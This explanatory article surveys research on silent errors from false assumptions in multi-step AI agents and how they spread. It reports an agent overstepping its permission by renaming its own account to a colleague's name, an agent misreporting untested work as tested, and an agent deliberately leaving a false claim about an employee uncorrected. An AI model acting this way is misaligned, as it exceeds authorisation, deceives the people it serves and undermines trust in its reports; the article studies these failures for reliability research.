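# False assumptions in AI agents: how silent errors spread through multi-step tasks

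## What is a silent error from a false assumption?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. People use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and operate websites. These tasks can take dozens or hundreds of steps, each building on what the agent has done and seen so far. A silent error from a false assumption occurs when the agent assumes something untrue early on, such as that a file was saved or an order has arrived, and carries on competently from there with no crash or warning.

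### Waiting for Alex

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in an imaginary software firm with its own code host, file store, task tracker and chat. A second language model plays the colleagues the agent can message, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In one task, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, download ("clone") it and start a server.

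In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined the released log of one attempt at this task by an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. Its second browser action opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed an address for the repository and one for the wiki, and ran two web searches, all without success. Then it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

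From that point the agent answered every prompt to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did this 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had cloned nothing, and it never restored the account's old name. (Xu and colleagues mention the pattern briefly, under the heading "Deceiving oneself", as an agent renaming another user. The log shows that the agent renamed itself.)

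The renaming is bizarre, but each turn spent waiting makes sense on the false assumption that Alex Turner has been asked the question, because an employee who can't continue without a colleague's answer would wait for it. The 81 turns together make less sense, since most people would have chased the reply or tried someone else long before the last one. Wang and colleagues remark that no single step in the run is a familiar model error, and that the damage comes from how the steps connect. That is slightly overstated, because taking over a colleague's name is a mistake by any standard, but it is right about the 81 waiting turns, which make up most of the run and look harmless one at a time.

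This is one run by a model from 2024, on a benchmark where the best agent in the original paper completed 30% of the tasks. It illustrates the error but isn't evidence of how common it is.

### The agent and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. In the simulated firm, a program called OpenHands gave the model its earlier history and the latest observation, and the model chose an action. OpenHands then carried out that action in a terminal, a Python session or a web browser, and returned the result as the next observation. This kind of software is called a harness. It assembles the model's input, runs its tools and decides when it stops. Wang and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. Distinguishing the model from the harness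 is still useful because some errors come from the harness alone.

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run. The Nova Pro trajectory is a log of 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything in the firm.

Wang and colleagues write a trajectory with the underlying states included, as

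x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, …, o_T, x_T

where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is what the agent observes as the action's result. The notation makes one thing easy to see. The agent gets the o's. It never gets the surroundings in x directly, only whatever part of them turns up in an observation, and it has to choose the next a on that basis.

### The world and the record

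*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) provides a convenient pair of terms for this gap. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues stop an agent in the middle of a task and divide its situation into the world and the record. The world is the actual state of the things the agent acts on, such as database rows, saved values and files on a disk. The record is everything the agent is shown, including the task, its past actions, its reasoning between them, and receipts. A receipt is the message a tool returns reporting what an action did, such as a confirmation that an email went out.

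The record describes the world, but the description can be wrong. A mistaken action has real consequences, and the record may describe them completely, partly or falsely. In a simple example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent can end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the booking succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

In Pakhomov and colleagues' data, an agent's record disagreed with the world more often because the agent had stored a wrong value than because a tool had malfunctioned and returned a false receipt. Their agents worked on a benchmark in which they filled the empty squares of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square and then committing it. In 393 of the 1,074 episodes that the agent declared done, more than a third, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set.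 The receipt correctly confirmed that the tool had stored the value, but it did not cover whether the value was right. On a second benchmark, which imitates everyday apps, all 72 of the successful database writes that the team examined had taken effect, so the researchers had to create the mismatch themselves. They say that neither design estimates how often record and world disagree in real use. The grid episodes do show that the problem did not end with the models of 2024, since the test cases drawn from them came from runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

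The record need not be false throughout. In the Nova Pro run the world contained two accounts called Alex Turner and a question sitting in Mike Chen's messages. The record contained the evidence for both, since the directory page listed the name twice and the header of the conversation named the recipient. It also contained a growing pile of the agent's own statements that it was waiting for Alex. True and false material sat side by side in the agent's input, and the agent went on from the false part. (This is common in failed runs: Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error, before the failure, in 72% of the 95 they examined.)

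### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computer systems had terms for this long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that are still in use. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying one takes judgement.

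In the Nova Pro run, the failure is the easiest to identify, because the user wanted a cloned repository and a running server and got neither. The error is the deviation in the agent's state that began when it sent the message, after which it acted as though it had asked Alex Turner. Wang and colleagues identify the fault as the agent's earlier decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory, though it is also defensible to choose the moment when the agent opened the wrong conversation.

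A false assumption is therefore an error, the middle step in the chain. A fault causes it, and it may cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the part of the system that its users can see. If Mike Chen had known the address and sent it, the agent could have cloned the repository and finished the task while still mistaking him for Alex. But the renamed account would have remained, and that is a second error, in the company's directory rather than in the agent. Wang and colleagues distinguish the outcome a task requires from the actions it authorises. Nobody had authorised changes to the user directory, regardless of what happened with the server.

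The same definitions explain how an error can be silent. A fault usually changes a component's internal state first, without yet affecting the visible service. A fault can also lie dormant, producing no error until something activates it. For example, a wrong delivery date in a supplier's document does no harm until an agent reads it and plans around it. A silent error is one that produces no alarm, crash or visible oddity when it occurs. The chat program accepted the message to Mike Chen because the message was valid. The recipient's name was on the screen, so the error could be seen, but nothing interrupted the run.

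Wang and colleagues call what went wrong inside the agent a belief. Here the word means only what would have to be true for the agent's actions to make sense. It leaves open whether a language model believes anything in the way a person does. One weakness of this usage is that several assumptions can fit the same behaviour. A model that has just written that it is waiting for Alex may write so again largely because the sentence is already in its input, which would make the later reports weaker evidence of a belief about Alex than they seem. This makes little difference for tracing the damage, because waiting could only have helped if the question had reached Alex, and it hadn't.

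### Errors of other kinds

A crash is the clearest contrast to a silent error, because the program stops and usually leaves an error message. But a harness can hide a crash. Wang and colleagues found this in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection, a content filter at the model's provider rejected a request, which crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. No false assumption caused these crashes, but anyone who read only the final answer would have wrongly assumed that the agents had produced it.

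In a slip, the agent understands the situation but carries out the action incorrectly. Xu and colleagues describe agents that got stuck on a welcome pop-up in the firm's file store because they failed to click the "x" that closes it. Slips and false assumptions are easy to confuse because they often occur in the same run. Opening Mike Chen's conversation may well have been a slip, but the false assumption began when the agent acted as if Alex had received the question.

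Language models also make things up, but an invented detail becomes an assumption only when a later step relies on it. Wang and colleagues retell a case from HyperAgent, a system in which a planner hands work to other agents. The task was to fix a slider in a Python plotting library that stopped other controls from responding. The testing agent ran a script that opened an interactive window and needed someone to operate it by hand, so the only output was a routine message about fonts. It still reported that the problem was solved, and added at the end that the output shown was "just an example". The planner thanked it for the test results, declared the fix tested and ended the task. If the planner had read that last line and asked for a real test, the invented result would not have become an assumption.

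Unlike a liar, an agent that makes a false assumption acts on the falsehood. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a case that involves both a lie and a false assumption. Agents speaking for several employees were discussing in a shared channel who should take which task. The agent for an employee called Alice wrote that she had never done a staged rollout (releasing a change to users in steps), although Alice had said that she had done two. In its next step it noticed: "I've now posted a false statement to the channel." It considered a public correction but left the claim standing because it was useful, though it was candid with Alice about this. The mistake had become a deliberate deception. Another participant later cited the claim as a reason why the task didn't suit Alice. The agent for an employee called Bob also passed it on to him in good faith, so on Bob's side the claim was a false assumption.

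A wrong goal is harder to distinguish from a false assumption, because an agent can be mistaken about what its task is. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the team worked on a question the user had not asked. To an observer, this looks like an agent pursuing its own goal. The test is whether correcting the mistake would change what the agent does. A team with the wrong brief would turn to the right question once it had the right brief, whereas an agent with a different goal would carry on as before. By that test, the run with Alex Turner involved a false assumption, at least from the message onwards, because an agent that wanted the repository and believed it had written to Mike Chen would have had no reason to wait for Alex.

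## Where do the false assumptions come from?

The Nova Pro agent created its own false assumption by writing to the wrong colleague. In other runs, the instructions or a tool's reply contain false information, and an agent can reason soundly from it and still go wrong. The causes below overlap, and one run can involve several.

### A false brief

An agent's brief is the information it has before its first action, usually the user's request, standing instructions and tool documentation. If part of the brief is false, the agent has little to check it against.

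*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests how one wrong name in documentation affects agents' answers. The researchers ran agents on seven open-weight models and asked them to count the records that met certain conditions in nine public research databases. The agents queried the databases through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. With correct documentation, the agents gave the right count in 92.1% of runs. When the researchers changed the name of one filter in the documentation, the agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. A database that doesn't recognise a filter may ignore it and count records without applying it, so the agents received a plausible number and reported it.

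A managing agent can also introduce the false statement. In some of the failed runs described earlier, one garbled the user's accurate brief before passing it on, so the team received a false brief.

### Gaps in the instructions

A brief can also be true but incomplete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database question that asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". An agent can choose its own time limit, write a valid query and return a count, with nothing in the result to show that the limit was a guess.

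One benchmark contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictions. The agent can question a simulated human, who reveals a detail only when asked about it. Four models from early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given every detail in advance, but only 5–39% when they had to ask. On the coding tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

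These falls overstate how badly the agents spot gaps, because a task counts as solved only if the agent fills every gap. If the gaps are independent, an agent that finds 60% of them will find all four gaps in a task about one time in eight. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it was still low, at 14% to 61% on the database tasks and 24% to 36% on the coding tasks.

Newer models do better, at least when their instructions require them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to clarify important details with a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, produced software that passed every test on 67 of the tasks.

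Li and colleagues measured how much asking questions helped by running GPT-5.6 Luna under three conditions. It passed 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking therefore closed a little over three-fifths of the gap. The 6% probably exaggerates how badly the agent guessed what clients wanted, because the tests also depended on details that may have been impossible to guess, such as how to start the program and how to format its output.

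A default isn't wrong just because it is a default. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that agents could already do and removed information about the goal, the rules to follow, the data to use or the background. On 100 coding tasks altered in this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a simulated user for help in only 11% of attempts, and it solved 79% of the tasks whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one. So many of Sonnet's silent defaults must have been right, or at least harmless. (The team had deliberately included 35 tasks in which agents could reliably infer the missing detail, so the rates depend on that mix.)

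Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague detail could be worse than a missing one. Agents that read a phrase like "the file" often confidently picked the wrong file, whereas they may have recognised the gap more easily when the detail was left out entirely.

How readily an agent asks questions depends partly on what it knows about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was present and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. How readily an agent asks also depends on the model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three models through 300 sessions of incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the run for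 GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet 4.5. By then, an agent may have based much of its work on a guess.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that ordinary benchmarks discourage agents from asking questions, because a lucky guess scores the same as a checked answer. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for well-aimed questions, both its questions and its success rate improved. This suggests that the failure to ask is at least partly a habit that training can change.

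An agent that doesn't ask for clarification can still state its assumptions, which gives the user a chance to object. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated. In the paper's hypothetical example, a traveller who relies on public transport books a room based on an itinerary and later discovers that the itinerary assumes a car.

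### Facts the agent never obtained

Sometimes the agent could get the missing fact but doesn't. The Nova Pro agent, for instance, guessed an address for the repository before asking anyone for the real one.

An agent that doesn't look can also fail to notice that information is missing. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for inspecting the databases but still let it ask questions, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This was because most gaps became apparent only when the agent compared the question it was given with what the database contained.

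In other cases the agent tries to get the fact and fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in the files, databases and web services that four agents used. In 78% of the runs where the operating system refused access to a file, the agents ended without claiming a result, which is the honest outcome. In 15% they gave a wrong or unsupported answer.

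### Tools that fail quietly

A refusal is visible, but tools can also go wrong without an error message. *Tools Fail* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, was an early study of these silent failures. According to Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), Sun and colleagues gave models a faulty calculator, among other tests. The models often accepted its wrong answers, though a short warning that the tool might be wrong helped.

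Kraishan's own experiment tested six more recent models on 24 multi-step tasks, with one planted fault per run. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%, the rate was 58.8%. That figure overstates how often they detected the planted fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials without one (partly because the test environment produced real errors of its own). Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference.

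An agent can go wrong by assuming that partial data is complete. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, a planted fault cut a file short, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. Faults of this kind led to wrong answers stated as fact in 38% of runs, more than any other kind they planted. The researchers call such answers fabrications, but that seems the wrong word here, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received and wrongly assumed that it had them all.

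Public services already have faults like these. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 research APIs, and 11 answered at least one as though nothing were wrong, with the standard status code for success. Ten ignored a misnamed filter, which made counts up to 691 times too large. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. The team could test whether 14 of the APIs returned as many records as requested, and six returned fewer without giving an error.

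To see what agents do with such replies, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 records in which they could plant faults and still know the right answer. Agents on the seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74% of the runs with a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4%, although it answered 98.6% of the questions correctly when the catalogue was working. (The team ran the OpenAI models on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company, and can't release those logs, so outsiders can't recheck the figures.)

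No single reply in these tests reveals the fault, because the reply is well formed and agrees with itself. Repeating the request doesn't help either, since the service returns the same wrong number. Finding the fault takes different queries. Suppose that an agent wants to know how many human samples come from blood. If N stands for the count that the service returns, then a working service must satisfy

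N(human and blood) + N(human and not blood) = N(human)

If the service ignores the second condition, both terms on the left equal N(human), so the left side is twice the right. The agent can discover this without knowing any of the true numbers, but it has to send two more requests to check a result that looked fine.

### Observations misread or dropped

An agent can also misread correct information. Li and colleagues questioned their agents about the requirements after the client had finished answering. Depending on the model, the agents gave an incorrect answer or no substantive answer on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Each task had about five requirements, so if misreadings are independent, roughly 13% to 28% of the tasks would contain at least one.

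Pu and colleagues used a judge model (a language model that assesses another agent's work) to review the logs of attempts in which the agent had asked the user a question. The judge found that the agent had misinterpreted a reply in 30% of these attempts for GPT-5.2 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. This evidence is rougher because it depends on the judge's reading of the logs.

The cause is harder to identify when Dip and colleagues' harness told agents outright that a count had failed a check. In 64.4% of the runs with such a warning, the agent reported the count anyway. The agents didn't entirely overlook the warning, since 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it and the agents' stated confidence fell by more than half. A better explanation is that they treated the task as requiring a number. When the researchers added a line permitting the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning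 fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

### Outdated knowledge

A language model's general knowledge comes from training text that ends at some date, and the model has no clock. If the harness doesn't supply today's date, the agent has to look it up or infer it, and a guess based on training text is likely to be too early. The same problem affects prices, software versions and anything else that changes after training.

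Giving an agent newer information may not correct its outdated assumptions. In *Beyond Fluency*, Google engineers Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) write that agents often fail to update their beliefs when search results contradict their training data. The engineers base this claim on earlier work and did not test it themselves.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines the broader problem of agents relying on what they already expect. It compares two versions of an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. One version relied on the model's existing expectations about what each action would do. The other could test those expectations and use the rules that passed. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 45% for the first version and 76% for the second. The household's rules never changed, so the experiment tested expectations that were wrong or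 incomplete from the start and provides only indirect evidence about expectations that have gone out of date.

### Guesses that become facts in memory

Long runs can produce more text than a model can take in, so agents and harnesses condense it into summaries or stored notes. Condensing can easily remove a word such as "probably". Caveats can also be lost without a long-term memory, as when the planner in the HyperAgent run described earlier ignored the testing agent's caveat.

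The *EvoBelief* agent may propose a rule after one surprising result, but it can't rely on the rule until separate episodes and tests have supported it. Successes that come from following the rule don't count as new support. Without a restriction like this, an agent can retrieve its own guess from memory, act on it, and take the absence of problems as confirmation.

### A world that changed after the agent looked

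An observation can be true when the agent makes it and false by the time the agent uses it. Dip and colleagues had this problem with one of their automatic checks, which changes the value in a filter, for example from one year to another, and compares the two counts. If the counts are identical, the service is probably ignoring the filter. In four cases the service's total changed slightly between the two requests, so the counts differed and a wrong answer passed the check. The harness made the observations in these cases, but an agent that reads a stock level and places an order ten steps later runs the same risk.

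### What could the agent have checked?

The causes differ in what an agent could have done about them at the time.

| Cause | Check open to the agent |
|---|---|
| False brief | Compare it with a second description, if there is one |
| Gap in the instructions | Ask the user, or look if the answer is on file |
| Fact never obtained | Look it up, or report that it is unavailable |
| Quiet tool failure | Send different queries or use another tool |
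| Observation misread or dropped | Reread the record |
| Outdated knowledge | Look up the date or the current documentation |
| Guess stored as a fact | Return to the original evidence, if the harness kept it |
| Changed world | Look again just before acting |

Some of these checks take little effort and work well. When Dip and colleagues had the harness compare each request with the API's published list of filters, wrong answers caused by the altered documentation fell from 89.8% to 21.0%. But the list contains only filter names, so when the documentation gave the right name for a filter and the wrong format for its value, the comparison detected no errors and every answer was wrong.

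Other checks exist, but agents handle them badly. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the counting check themselves, wrong answers on the faulty catalogue fell to 4.5%. But correct answers on the working catalogue also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to give a number.

Sometimes the agent also has no way to discover that an assumption is false. In HiL-Bench, the missing details exist only in the simulated human's notes, so an agent that can't ask can recognise the gap but can't fill it. A faulty tool can be worse, because it may give no sign that anything is wrong. One fault that Dip and colleagues planted made a filter match word stems instead of whole words. The count was wrong in 32 of 36 tests, yet the totals always added up and the counting check never flagged a problem. An agent that saw only those counts would have had almost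 no chance of detecting the error.

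## How does one false assumption spread through later steps?

When an agent makes a false assumption, every later step that uses it goes wrong for the same reason. People often estimate an agent's reliability on a long task as pⁿ, where p is the probability that each step succeeds and n is the number of steps. At p = 0.99 and n = 20, that gives about 82%. The formula suits occasional, unrelated mistakes, but not errors that come from the same false assumption.

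### What the formula leaves out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out two conditions behind the formula. Every step must have the same chance of success regardless of what happened at the others, and the agent must never correct a mistake. Under those conditions, the chance of success falls to a level s after about

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At p = 0.99 it falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 after 693. The researchers conclude that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

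Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to pay a batch of invoices for a British company. At step 2, it opens a spreadsheet of amounts with no currency marked and assumes they are in euros, but in 5% of cases they are in dollars. If each step is otherwise 99% reliable, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or about 78%.

That is only four points lower than before, but the extra failures are harder to find. From step 3 onwards, the agent adds up the amounts correctly, converts euros to pounds at the right rate and pays the totals it calculated. Anyone who checks each of these steps against its inputs will find no new errors. In about 4% of runs, the agent makes no other mistake and still pays the suppliers the wrong sums.

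Making the other steps more accurate doesn't solve this. If p rises to 0.999, the success rate rises to 93%, but the agent still assumes the wrong currency in 5% of runs. Those runs go from less than a quarter of the failures to nearly three-quarters. Even if the agent carried out every other step perfectly, it would succeed at most 95% of the time.

The formula can also underestimate the success rate. If we ignore unrelated mistakes and count step 2 and the 18 steps after it as wrong whenever the currency is wrong, 4.75% of all steps are wrong. Putting p = 0.9525 into the formula then gives a success rate of 38%, but the true rate is 95%. The formula predicts too many failed runs because shared errors cluster in a few runs. Within a failed run, these errors are harder to spot than scattered ones because they are consistent with one another.

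### How long can the assumption survive?

The second condition, that the agent never corrects itself, is also too strict. A later step may expose the assumption as false, for example if the agent opens an invoice with a dollar sign on it. If each of the 18 later steps has a 10% chance of doing this, the assumption goes undetected 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). If the chance is 2% per step, it goes undetected 70% of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the agent's ordinary work leads it to look at the evidence again.

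Some false assumptions are easier to expose than others, but these figures treat them all alike. Suppose that half of them have a 20% chance of exposure at each step and the other half have none. The average is still 10%, but now 51% of the assumptions survive. The word-stem filter described earlier belongs to the second half, at least for an agent that sees only the counts. A longer task gives the agent more chances to discover a mistake only if some of the steps could reveal it.

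An agent can also see evidence that its assumption is false and still not correct it. The Nova Pro agent kept waiting for Alex even though the wrong colleague's name was on its screen.

### A comparison with imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied a related problem before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the program makes errors at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert encounters. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the number of bad steps over a task of T steps can be of the order of εT², rather than the εT one might expect.

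The reason is that one mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went. Imagine a program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the edge of the road, so once the program drifts, it has little to copy. The low error rate ε says nothing about how it will behave there. In the worst case, a mistake at any step spoils that step and every remaining one. Adding up the possible losses from a mistake at each step gives at most

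ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1) / 2

With ε = 1% and no recovery, the expected number of bad steps is about 0.5 in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, or about seventy times as many in a task ten times as long. (The sum gives a higher limit of 50.5 for the longer task because it counts some steps more than once.) A learner that always recovers within k steps has at most about εTk bad steps, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task, so the quadratic growth comes from the failure to recover.

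Sinha and colleagues, engineers at Google, compare errors in agents to this kind of compounding but give no measurements. They also write that reliability decays exponentially with length. That follows from pⁿ when the formula's conditions hold, whereas the imitation-learning result gives an upper limit on total cost.

The comparison partly holds, because a false assumption can also spoil every later step. But language models learn from text in which people find and fix mistakes, and developers train many models further on the models' own attempts at tasks, so a mistake needn't leave them without guidance. The cause of the damage can also differ. The driving program fails because it hasn't learned what to do at the edge of the road. The agent with the invoices can handle euros correctly, and nothing about its situation looks unfamiliar, so it can carry out each later step competently and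 still pay the wrong amount.

### Do earlier mistakes cause new ones?

Later steps can inherit a false assumption and otherwise be correct, but a model may also become more likely to make new mistakes once its record contains old ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign of this in question answering. The researchers collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then defended with a false explanation. When tested on those explanations separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models often had the knowledge to reject the false claims, and seem to have made them because they fitted an answer already given.

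Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested a similar effect over many turns. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or have to make a plan. The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

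All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns, so the models' per-turn accuracy was falling as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the input grew longer or because it contained the models' earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

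Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still became less accurate when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of the useful ability to continue patterns. A model that follows correct examples in its input may also follow incorrect ones.

Training models to reason explicitly made a bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained to "think", or write out their reasoning before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step or check their answers did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Removing the earlier history did reduce it, which fits the observation that the thinking models didn't refer back to previous answers in their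 reasoning.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, both with at least 80% accuracy.

In this experiment, a model could ignore its old answers and work out the total again because every word and its number stayed in the input. The results therefore don't show that reasoning models have solved the problem of false assumptions. In the invoice example, the agent could discard all its calculations, reread the unmarked spreadsheet and assume euros again. Fresh reasoning helps much less when the mistake comes from the brief or a faulty tool than when it lies in the model's own answers.

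The researchers score a turn as accurate if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. A model that starts with a wrong total of 40 and adds 7 to get 47 has made no new mistake by this measure, though its answer is still wrong. Self-conditioning is a rise in new mistakes, which can happen with or without an inherited one.

The adding task is artificial, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues say that further training might change the results. But they also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including the simulated household ALFWorld.

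*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one in long written answers. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as model size increased. Part of the reason could be that a model with little information about a topic makes many mistakes about it. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio still rose, from 1.08 to 1.71.

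The ratio can rise with model size because larger models make fewer mistakes after a correct claim, so a higher ratio doesn't mean that they make more mistakes. Difficult details may also cluster within a topic that the model partly knows, which may explain some of the pattern without one false claim causing the next. The adding experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it changed the history in a controlled way.

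### The routes it can take

Contamination is the reuse of a particular false assumption in later reasoning, memory, messages or actions. It can be hard to see because later text may not repeat the assumption. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as reusing a false assumption if it states the assumption, or if its conclusion or action would no longer be justified without it. An instruction to pay a supplier £8,600 may not mention euros, but if the agent got that figure by converting from euros, the instruction depends on the false assumption that the original amount was in euros.

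A false assumption spreads most directly through the agent's own plan. Once the invoice agent has written its guess about the currency into its task list as the instruction "convert from euros", it can carry out that instruction without reconsidering which currency the spreadsheet used. Later tasks may also depend on the conversion, such as checking whether the converted total fits the month's budget.

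The assumption can spread further through memory, because a summary may keep "amounts in EUR" but omit the caveat that the file gave no currency. The same can happen in a message to another agent, which often includes a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example from a manufacturer. One agent misreads a chart and forecasts demand for 105,000 units when the chart shows 10,500. A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books lorries and warehouse space. The three later agents do their jobs properly given the forecast, but they have no chance to correct the misreading because their tasks don't require them to see the chart.

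An assumption lasts longer once an agent writes it to a file. Suppose the invoice agent saves a tidier copy of the spreadsheet with the heading "Amount (EUR)". Nothing in the file shows that the heading began as a guess, so if the agent opens the copy later, the heading will look like information from the company's accounts. It will look the same to a different agent that opens the file next month and has no access to the first agent's reasoning.

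External actions spread an assumption further by changing the world to fit it. In the manufacturer's case, the planning agent receives both the forecast and a confirmation that the materials are on their way. The confirmation exists only because another agent acted on the forecast, so it isn't independent evidence of high demand, though it looks like it. The receipts for wrong values in Pakhomov and colleagues' grid tasks were circular in the same way. Actions also do damage that remains after an agent corrects its assumption. If the invoice agent discovers the dollar amounts a day later, the payments will already have gone out.

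### When the agents work in a team

A team with more agents has more chances to catch a mistake, but the mistake can also spread to more agents. Xie and colleagues studied this spread in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about the move of a data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on the notice.

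In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer or tester. The frameworks differed mainly in how fast it spread. Where agents worked in a chain, the notice passed from one to the next. Where a coordinator directed several workers, it spread to all of them once the coordinator adopted it. Where agents shared their messages with the whole group, almost all had it within three message steps.

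The researchers describe the spread with a model like those used for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the falsehood in round t. In the next round it becomes

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where j runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. The number β is the chance that one contaminated message persuades an agent, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the falsehood in a given round. The first term covers agents that keep the falsehood, and the second covers those that newly adopt it.

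When the researchers fitted the model to groups in which agents read one another's messages, they estimated β at 0.37, which means that an agent that reads one contaminated message has a 37% chance of adopting the falsehood. An agent that reads three has a 75% chance. The model treats the three messages as separate attempts at persuasion, which seems a fair description of what the agents did. But together they are no stronger as evidence than one message, because all three trace back to the same notice.

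The fitted values of δ ranged from zero to 0.025 across the team structures, so agents almost never abandoned the notice once they had adopted it. These values are close to the pessimistic case in the invoice example, where each step had a 2% chance of exposing the error.

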